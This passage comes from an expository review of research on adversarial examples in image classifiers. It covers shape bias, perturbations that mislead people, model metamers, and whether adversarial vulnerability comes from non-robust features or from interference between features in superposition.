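The trend is clear, although the criticisms of the mixed images apply to every row. The two rows for CLIP differ only in the wording of the categories, which suggests that shape bias is not a fixed property of a network. Gavrikov and colleagues likewise moved one vision-language model's shape bias between 49% and 72% just by changing the instructions, with little effect on accuracy. They found that the image network passes on both shape and texture cues, and that the language model then tends to suppress one. The models in their study date from 2023 and early 2024, so the range may not hold for current ones.

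Jaini and colleagues suspected that the generators' scores came from being trained to remove noise. Noise destroys fine detail first, so learning to remove it teaches a model about the coarse layout of an image. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% if the test images were noisy too. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, cite a later finding that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the generators' advantage. They also trained one network design with eleven mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. On each of six comparisons with people, including the mixed images, the most human-like network had an intermediate mixture. Learning to generate images therefore doesn't fully explain why some networks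 resemble people, and a good part of a "human" shape bias may come from ignoring fine detail.

Guiding image networks with language during training also seems to shift them from texture to shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift.

A network that follows shape may still make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by luck:

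$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

If two observers are each right on 90% of images, independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of them. The statistic $\kappa$ measures how far their actual agreement exceeds that chance level, as a fraction of the most it could. If they match on 90% of images, $\kappa=0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. Over 17 sets of distorted images, Jaini and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of 0.31 between people and Imagen, the best of their models, and 0.21 between people and ResNet-50. Chang Ortega and colleagues report about 0.39 between two people. Imagen's shape bias is as high as a person's, but its mistakes match people's less closely than another person's do, though more closely than ResNet-50's.

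The claim that networks rely mainly on texture was roughly right for networks before 2020, if "texture" includes small pieces of shape, but not for networks in general. The broader claim that networks and people see differently has held up better.

### Perturbations that sway people

If people and networks used entirely different cues, a perturbation designed to fool a network should not mislead a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They put a filter in front of each network to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision. The perturbations were visible, changing each pixel value by up to 32 or 40 out of 255 depending on the condition, but people with time to look generally still saw the original object.

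In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed to the wrong category than when the same perturbation was added upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same amount and kind of noise but hardly affects networks. In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, a person might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the category that the perturbation pointed to more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

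All seven of these researchers later joined a larger study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. One experiment showed people two versions of the same picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat, even when the picture was of something unrelated, such as an omelette. Other rounds asked for the more truck-like version of the same pair, so people couldn't succeed just by choosing the clearer or the noisier image.

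When perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people, measured with nearly 400 participants, was tiny but reliable, and it grew with larger perturbations. In a direct comparison, people preferred perturbations made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network. The transformer was also somewhat more shape-biased.

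Other experiments with fooling images disagree about how much people and networks share. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably guess how a machine would label such images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers, and reports agreement near chance once the experimenters controlled for this. The omelette experiment is less open to that objection because both versions share the same obvious features. But its effect was two percentage points, so most of the difference between people and networks remains.

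Perturbations computed from robust models can change how people categorize an image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a total perturbation size of 30, which is about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 barely changed people's answers, but with those from an adversarially trained one, about 90% of answers were no longer the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category out of nine, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

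These are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people see the change. They show that a robust model and a person are sensitive to many of the same directions of change, although people needed perturbations about twice as strong as another network of the same kind did to be affected equally.

### Images that only one network recognises

The opposite of an adversarial example is a change that people notice but that doesn't affect a network's response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where two different mixtures of light can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye.

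To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Ilyas and colleagues had filtered their training images in much the same way. Activations that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the metamer too.

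Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People did well with metamers from early layers, which look almost like the original. They were close to chance with metamers from the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did networks for recognising spoken words.

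Texture bias does not explain why people find networks' metamers hard to recognise. Metamers from networks trained on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues were just as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise than training with random noise of the same size, which did not help. But metamers from the late layers of robust models were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so robustness itself is probably not the cause of the improvement.

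Other networks couldn't recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers either, whereas adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks. Whatever makes a network classify noise as a dog seems to be largely specific to that network. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matching several networks at once could look natural and be recognisable, even when they came from late layers.

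The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that finds images further from the original than metamers are. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than metamers. A network's set of equivalent images therefore contains sensible pictures as well as noise, and a gradient search that starts from noise tends to find the noise. Metamers are still real failures, because the network treats them as equivalent to the photograph, but they are not representative of all the images it treats that way.

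### Human cues and readable features

Sharing people's cues and being readable are separate properties, and these experiments supply examples in both directions.

A BagNet classifies a photograph by summing scores from its patches, so unlike a person, it would give the same answer if someone cut up the photograph and rearranged the patches. But if it answers "tench" because of patches that show fingers on a greenish background, anyone can check that description on new photographs. This explains the answer better than we could explain the same answer from most networks that rely on the fish's outline, although how a BagNet gets from a patch to its features is as hard to follow as in any ResNet.

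A strong shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a network is readable. An 81% shape bias did not make one network's metamers any more recognisable, and Imagen's 99% describes its answers without showing how it computes them. People agree with one another almost perfectly about shapes, but their brains are still hard to read, as Filan noted.

Metamers have one consequence for readability. If noise produces the same late-layer activations as a photograph of a dog, it also activates every late feature that the photograph does. A researcher who had described one of those features as "dog head" after checking thousands of photographs would be wrong about the noise. The description might still be good enough to explain what the network does with photographs, but not to predict what it does with any input, which is what somebody worried about attacks would want.

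A cue can be unreadable even if people and networks share it. In the omelette experiment, something in the perturbation influenced both the networks and the participants, but participants could choose the more cat-like picture slightly more often than chance without anyone knowing what made it cat-like. Veerabadran and colleagues did find that people tended to choose the perturbation with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16), which partly describes the cue.

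## Are adversarial perturbations hidden features or interference between readable ones?

The perturbations that fool networks look like noise, but Ilyas and colleagues concluded that they contain real evidence about the label that people can't see. If so, a list of a network's readable features leaves out part of what determines its answers. A later account explains the perturbations by superposition, in which a network stores its features in overlapping directions. On this account, an attack adds a little of many readable features at once, and their effects add up because the directions overlap. The perturbation would still look like noise, but someone who knew the features and their overlaps could explain why it works.

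### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Objections to the idea of hidden evidence came within months. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but contain nothing another network can learn from. An ordinary attack that changes a dog towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and blue is a real if weak sign of a plane, since planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such signs, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ with a low value of

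$$L(f,x',y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term is low when the attacked network $f$ gives the wrong label $y_{\text{target}}$. The second is low when the other ten networks still give the correct label $y$. Nakkiran then relabelled the images by a fixed rule, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a new network on them. These are the CIFAR-10 results with a cap of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value:

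| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | After training on relabelled images: correct label | After training on relabelled images: label the rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PGD) | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack almost always fooled the network it targeted but almost never fooled another network. A network trained on the relabelled images learned their visible content and apparently nothing else. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that these examples were bugs and noted that the result fit their earlier finding that networks learn most from the attacks that transfer best.

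In Ilyas and colleagues' original experiment, the invisible evidence clearly influenced the networks more than the visible content did. When Nakkiran used the ordinary attack, which limits the change to each pixel, the visible content had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the perturbation instead, the invisible evidence had slightly more influence, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks learned something from the invisible evidence each time, but whether they rely on it more than on the visible content seems to depend on the details of the attack.

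Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, with random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

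Nakkiran also objected to Ilyas and colleagues' definitions. For any robust feature, one can write down another function that gives the same values on all real images but different values on images very close to them. That function meets their definition of a useful non-robust feature, so every dataset has some, and we learn little about the data by finding them.

### Fragile pieces of visible things

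When a perturbation contains real evidence, that evidence may be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes non-robust features that respond to artefacts of a dataset from those that respond to small parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A whisker takes up few pixels, so a small perturbation can imitate or erase it, even though the perturbation may not look like anything on its own.

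They tested this by combining two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained classifiers on the relabelled images, which forced the classifiers to rely on non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on images filtered through a robust network, which should retain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have scored no better than chance.

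They did better than chance, though not by much. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, the classifiers trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on images filtered through robust networks. Those trained with a fixed rule, which should do worse than chance if they learned from visible content, scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gets about 11%, the classifiers trained with random targets scored 24% to 31% and those trained with a fixed rule scored 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are entangled with readable ones. They also found that robust networks are a better source of transferable attacks than ordinary ones. This is consistent with entanglement, because a perturbation aimed at a visible pattern would also change the non-robust features entangled with it.

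The test depends on the filter removing the ordinary non-robust features, but it probably leaves some in. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images filtered this way and attacked it with perturbations capped at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and most of the successful attacks also affected other networks trained on the same filtered images. Leftover non-robust features could therefore explain part of Springer and colleagues' modest scores. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly built from useful non-robust ones, which is close to what Springer's team had argued.

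Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are features in any general sense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they filtered images through a robust network and through a standard one, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained networks on each set, with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For the label-free methods, they then trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned. They divided each score by the same method's score with the original images.

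On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels gave 0.88 for robust features and 0.65 for non-robust ones, while training to remove noise gave 0.86 and 0.14. On CIFAR-10, the worst results among the four methods were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues called non-robust features shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

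That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The non-robust features were extracted from a network trained with labels, which had learned them because they help predict labels. Training a network to fill in missing patches doesn't favor a faint pattern for its value in predicting labels, even if the pattern really does occur more often in pictures of cats. The experiment does show that these features are much less prominent in the images than robust ones. It also makes it harder to argue that a network must depend on them to do well.

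### Attacks that only one network falls for

Bugs and real features may both cause adversarial examples, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each is. They attacked one network and tested the perturbed images on four others with the same design and training but different random starting weights. They measured how far the perturbation moved the four networks' average output, then divided this by the typical distance between their outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' output about as much as swapping a cat for a dog would, while a score near 0 means it affected only the attacked network.

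The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, counting an attack as specific to one network if it scored below 0.10.

| Training | Cap on each pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks specific to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
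| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest attacks mostly used quirks of one network, and larger ones nearly always used something the networks shared. The threshold of 0.10 is arbitrary, but a stricter one gives the same pattern. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images, ordinary attacks still produced the wrong target label 95.1% of the time. With attacks made by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases.

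Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%, both about chance.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose near neighbours also have a low loss, reduced one kind of attack without the other. With perturbations capped at 1/255, it cut the share of attacks that were specific to one network from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that exploited what the networks had in common was still about 3/255 on average, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

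Crawford and colleagues treat any perturbation that fools several networks as a feature of the data. That doesn't follow if networks trained on similar images also develop similar internal weaknesses, as the superposition account predicts.

### How small pushes add up

Suppose a layer stores features along directions $v_i$, each of length 1, so that its activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A later neuron can read feature $j$ by multiplying the activations by $v_j$. It gets

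$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. Each of the other features contributes its strength times its overlap with feature $j$. In an ordinary photograph most features are absent, so the sum has few nonzero terms and is usually small.

An attacker can make many of its terms nonzero at once. Write $c_i=v_i\cdot v_j$ for the overlaps, and suppose the attacker pushes feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ but must keep the total length of the push, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, at or below $\eta$. The reading of feature $j$ changes by $\sum_i c_i\delta_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

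$$\sum_i c_i\delta_i\;\le\;\eta\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2},$$

and the attacker reaches this maximum by pushing each feature in proportion to its overlap. For $n$ features with the same overlap $c$, the maximum is $\eta\,c\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, and an attacker can apply a push of length 0.5. Putting the whole push on one feature moves the target by $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. Spreading it equally across all 100 moves each feature by only 0.05, because $\sqrt{100\times0.05^2}=0.5$, but it moves the target by $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$. That is as far as the target would move if the attacker pushed it directly, even though none of the 100 features has changed much. Pushes of 0.05 in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the target by about 0.05.

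A network can filter out ordinary interference by ignoring weak readings. If two of the 100 features have their full value of 1, they move the target's reading by 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 removes that error but not the 0.5 that the attacker produces. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument about pixels rather than features. A real attacker can change only pixels and may not be able to push each feature separately, so the arithmetic shows what could happen but not how often.

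Elhage and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2022 and tested it in their toy networks. They limited the perturbation to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the most damaging one directly from the weights. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, according to the survey by Shi and colleagues.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

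Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea much further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Its weight matrix $W$ has one column per feature. A feature that the network has learned gets a column of length close to 1, and one that it ignores gets a column of length close to 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore roughly counts the stored features, and dividing by the number of dimensions $m$ gives features per dimension:

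$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\|W_i\|^2.$$

A network with more than one feature per dimension is in superposition. Gorton and Lewis increased the number of features per dimension by making features rarer in the training data, and vulnerability rose with it. The correlation between the two was about 0.99 when they used the older method of calculating attacks from the weights. They then tested the reverse by training the toy networks adversarially, which lowered the number of features per dimension. In their detailed comparison, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

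The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a network is. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are easier to attack than others.

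The formula can't be applied to a real network because nobody knows the network's true features. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Denser superposition should make reconstruction harder, so they took this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition.

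They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might instead leave a layer's activations varying along fewer dimensions. That would also make the activations easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped as much as before, or more.

They also counted active dictionary entries on attacked images. In the last stage of the standard network, ordinary images activated 126 entries on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This is what one would expect if attacks push many features at once. But the increase was only 12% to 39% in the earlier stages, and a single-step attack made almost no difference in the last stage. An autoencoder trained on normal images might also need many entries to describe any unfamiliar activation, whether or not those entries functioned as features in the network itself.

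Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They acknowledge that they can't show this in real networks, because nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in those networks and measure the effect on robustness.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

The most exact tests come from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input in their artificial task consists of pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers can recalculate the correct label after any perturbation. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

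Their network compresses the evidence with a matrix $W_e$ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then reads the score for class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The perturbation that most favours class $b$ over class $a$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

In the trained networks, evidence for each class enters along almost the same direction that the network later uses to read it. The formula therefore predicts that an attack will change the evidence for *every* class, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with the difference between $w_b$ and $w_a$. In a network with six classes in two dimensions, the perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92.

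The match alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the network is linear and the same formula gives the best attack on any linear classifier, whether or not its features overlap. Removing the overlaps provides stronger evidence. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another version, they kept one class perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

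They also used the task to explain why attacks transfer. Rotating all the directions together changes none of the overlaps, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Whether separately trained networks reach the same arrangement depends on the data. When the pieces of evidence were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Making the pieces of evidence occur in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When the researchers arranged the classes in a circle and made neighbours more likely to occur together, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

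The superposition account offers another explanation for why the same attacks work on different networks, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to shared non-robust features. Networks trained on similar photographs are exposed to features that occur together in the same ways, so they may develop the same overlaps and therefore the same vulnerabilities.

To see whether any of this applies to photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They treated the classes as features and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the *other* classes. An attack that turned "truck" into "car", for example, also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". These are the results for CIFAR-10's ten classes:

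| Dimensions in the last layer | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Some of the correlation in the narrow networks is unavoidable. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so a change that makes the network classify a truck as a car will almost inevitably change the other scores too. The overlaps predict little in the bottom row, which is closest to an ordinary classifier. Yet Shi and colleagues note that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these networks. The network with ten dimensions was still easy to attack, so overlap between its output classes can't be the main reason for its vulnerability. Overlap between features in earlier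 layers might be, but this experiment didn't measure it.

A layer can also use fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers whose last layer had 384 dimensions. As they increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but explicitly don't claim that it's necessary.

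### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training ought to reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes does the opposite. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* introduces a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each dictionary entry's share, $p_i$, of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is

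$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

and they define superposition as $F$ divided by the number of neurons. Four equally active entries give $F=4$. If one entry accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2, because rarely used entries count for little. In toy networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

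They applied it to networks trained adversarially on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late gains disappeared.

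Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping some if they don't. That could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used a ResNet18 on ImageNet, a much harder task for a network of that size. One team also measured reconstruction error, while the other measured the spread of activity over a dictionary. These needn't change together, and both depend on how well the autoencoder has found the network's features.

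More effective features don't always mean more interference. If a layer starts with far fewer effective features than neurons, it can add more without any overlapping. The results rule out the simple explanation that adversarial training works by reducing the number of features. They are weaker evidence against the idea that attacks exploit overlaps, because a network could add features and still arrange them so that the overlaps do less damage.

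### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tries to join the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because there are fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis's, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and labelled 30 of the features robust and 70 non-robust in advance. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training at the two highest levels of sparsity dropped none.

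The match is perfect, but the way the data were built makes a perfect match very likely. Elimadi's code multiplies the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, and this is the only difference between them. The network's loss is the squared reconstruction error, so failing to reconstruct a robust feature adds $(6.0/0.2)^2=900$ times as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a non-robust one.

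The attack is also much larger than the quiet features. Its length is a tenth of the average input's length, which comes almost entirely from the loud features. At 90% sparsity, an input contains about three loud features with values around 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9.4 and the attack has a length of about 0.94. A quiet feature, when present, has a value of about 0.19, so the attacker can change it by about five times its own size. A network that has to reconstruct the original input from the attacked one gains almost nothing by keeping such features.

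"Non-robust" therefore means "quiet" here. The experiment has no labels, so the features can't be useful or misleading in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The comparison with ordinary training is still informative, because the ordinary networks retained quiet features that adversarial training removed. But Elimadi counts a feature as retained if its column is at least 0.01 long, so some of those features may be barely stored.

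Elimadi's earlier experiment, which did not split the features into two groups, complicates the explanation. All 100 features followed the same distribution, yet adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition even when no feature is designed to be more fragile than another. A fairer test of the proposal would give every feature the same size and make only some of them unreliable predictors of a label under attack.

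### Can interference explain the relabelled images?

The relabelling experiment with a fixed rule remains the best evidence for hidden features. Gorton and Lewis explain it in one line of a table, saying that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", and report no experiment on it. Whether their explanation works depends on how much the networks have in common.

Suppose the target in the earlier example is a "cat" feature, and the 100 features that overlap with it represent unrelated things like bricks, wheels and grass. The attacker adds 0.05 of each to a picture of a dog, which activates the first network's "cat" feature at 0.5. A second network then trains on many such pictures, all labelled "cat". If its features don't have those overlaps, it can learn to label either dogs or faint mixtures of bricks, wheels and grass as "cat". Neither would help it recognise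 a real cat, and it should do worse than chance on normal images. Networks trained on Nakkiran's attacks did do worse than chance, unlike those trained on ordinary attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues effectively ruled out this version in 2019, when they discussed attacks that change only the useless part of a mixed feature. Goh (2019) had described such features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A reading of "cat" that is also affected by bricks and wheels is a mixed feature of this kind.

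The prediction changes if the second network develops the same overlaps. The added bricks, wheels and grass then produce a reading of "cat" in its hidden layers too, and its later layers can learn to connect that reading with the label "cat". A real cat produces the same reading in the usual way, so the network labels real cats correctly even though the perturbations it trained on contain no evidence about cats.

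Shared interference fits neither of the two cases that Engstrom and colleagues considered. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, had suggested that the second network was just copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies features, but argued that copying could succeed only if the attacks had changed features that are good for classification. With shared interference, the "cat" feature is good for classification, but the attacker activates it in a spurious way.

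The explanation works only if the second network develops the same overlaps when trained from scratch on strange labels. Stevinson and colleagues give some reason to think it might. In their toy task, correlations in the inputs largely determined the arrangement, and an invisible perturbation hardly changes which visible things occur together. Their vision transformers also developed similar overlaps between classes from different random starts, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99, but those networks were trained on correct labels. Interference could explain the result, but nobody has yet shown that it does, whereas Ilyas and colleagues predicted the result from their own account.

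The version with random targets is easier to explain away, because Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that leaked robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of its 88% accuracy. A useful experiment would therefore choose targets by the fixed rule and use toy networks with known features. If a second network learned the correct labels from attacks that worked purely by interference, the relabelling result would no longer distinguish the two accounts.

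### Each mechanism can work without the other

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task with 400 weak coordinates, a network that gave every coordinate its own neuron, with no overlap, would still be vulnerable if it was accurate. Their proof covers every possible classifier, so superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples can also arise without fragile evidence. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a network with enough dimensions resisted every attack, so the weakness came from compressing the evidence into too few dimensions. In Nakkiran's example with black and white squares, adversarial examples arose without fragile evidence or compression, because the network had memorised wrong labels.

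In a photograph classifier, both mechanisms probably contribute. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes which look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to have directions close together. The features whose directions overlap with "cat" may therefore be related to cats, unlike bricks or wheels. If they include fur and whiskers, an attack that strengthens them adds a little real evidence for a cat as well as some interference. Such an attack would be hard to distinguish from one that uses the fragile pieces of visible things that Springer and colleagues describe.

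The accounts differ more about what would make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues hold that whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and on which perturbations the attacker may use, so a network has to learn to do without fragile features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the decision. A network with more room might then keep the feature by storing it in a direction that doesn't interfere. Gorton and Lewis say that if superposition is the main cause, robustness means giving up the extra capacity that superposition provides.

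The two explanations also differ on whether someone could read what an attack does. The features in the toy experiments are readable because the researchers chose them, and those in the vision transformers are named classes. To test this in the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, researchers would have to break a perturbation's effect down into entries from an autoencoder's dictionary, check the descriptions of those entries on new images, and measure how much of the change in the classifier's answer passes through them. If most of the change passed through entries with accurate descriptions, the perturbation would be readable even though it looks like noise. If most of it passed through the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, hidden features could still be the explanation.

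Gorton and Lewis counted the active entries but didn't make these checks. They found 351 for an attacked image, so even if every entry had a clear description, the explanation for one wrong answer could still be a sum of several hundred small terms.

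## Are adversarially trained networks easier to read?

Nobody has yet explained an ordinary classifier's wrong answer as a sum of several hundred readable terms. Mądry suggested on his slide that we avoid this problem by intervening during training. That advice could rest on the mild claim that adversarial training makes networks easier to explain, or on the stronger training claim, that an ordinary network can't have an explanation that is both faithful and readable. The early evidence for the mild claim was mostly visual.

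### Gradients that follow the object

The gradient of an ordinary network's loss with respect to the pixels looks like static when drawn as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradients of adversarially trained networks and found that they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers only rescaled the pictures and clipped extreme values, so the result didn't depend on the built-in priors that Ilyas and colleagues objected to.

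They also let PGD change images far more than it had during training. The changed images looked like noisy copies of the originals when the network was an ordinary one, but could often pass for examples of another class when it was robust.

Tsipras and colleagues explained this by invariance. A network with a low loss under every allowed perturbation can't depend much on anything those perturbations can reverse. Researchers choose perturbations that people ignore, so the network learns to ignore some of the same things people do. This makes the network more likely to use the same features as people, but doesn't guarantee it, because people also ignore many changes that the training didn't include. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory".

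### Recovering an image from its activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the networks, at the next-to-last layer. Writing $R(x)$ for that layer's activations on image $x$, they took two images and searched for a change to the first that would give it the activations of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

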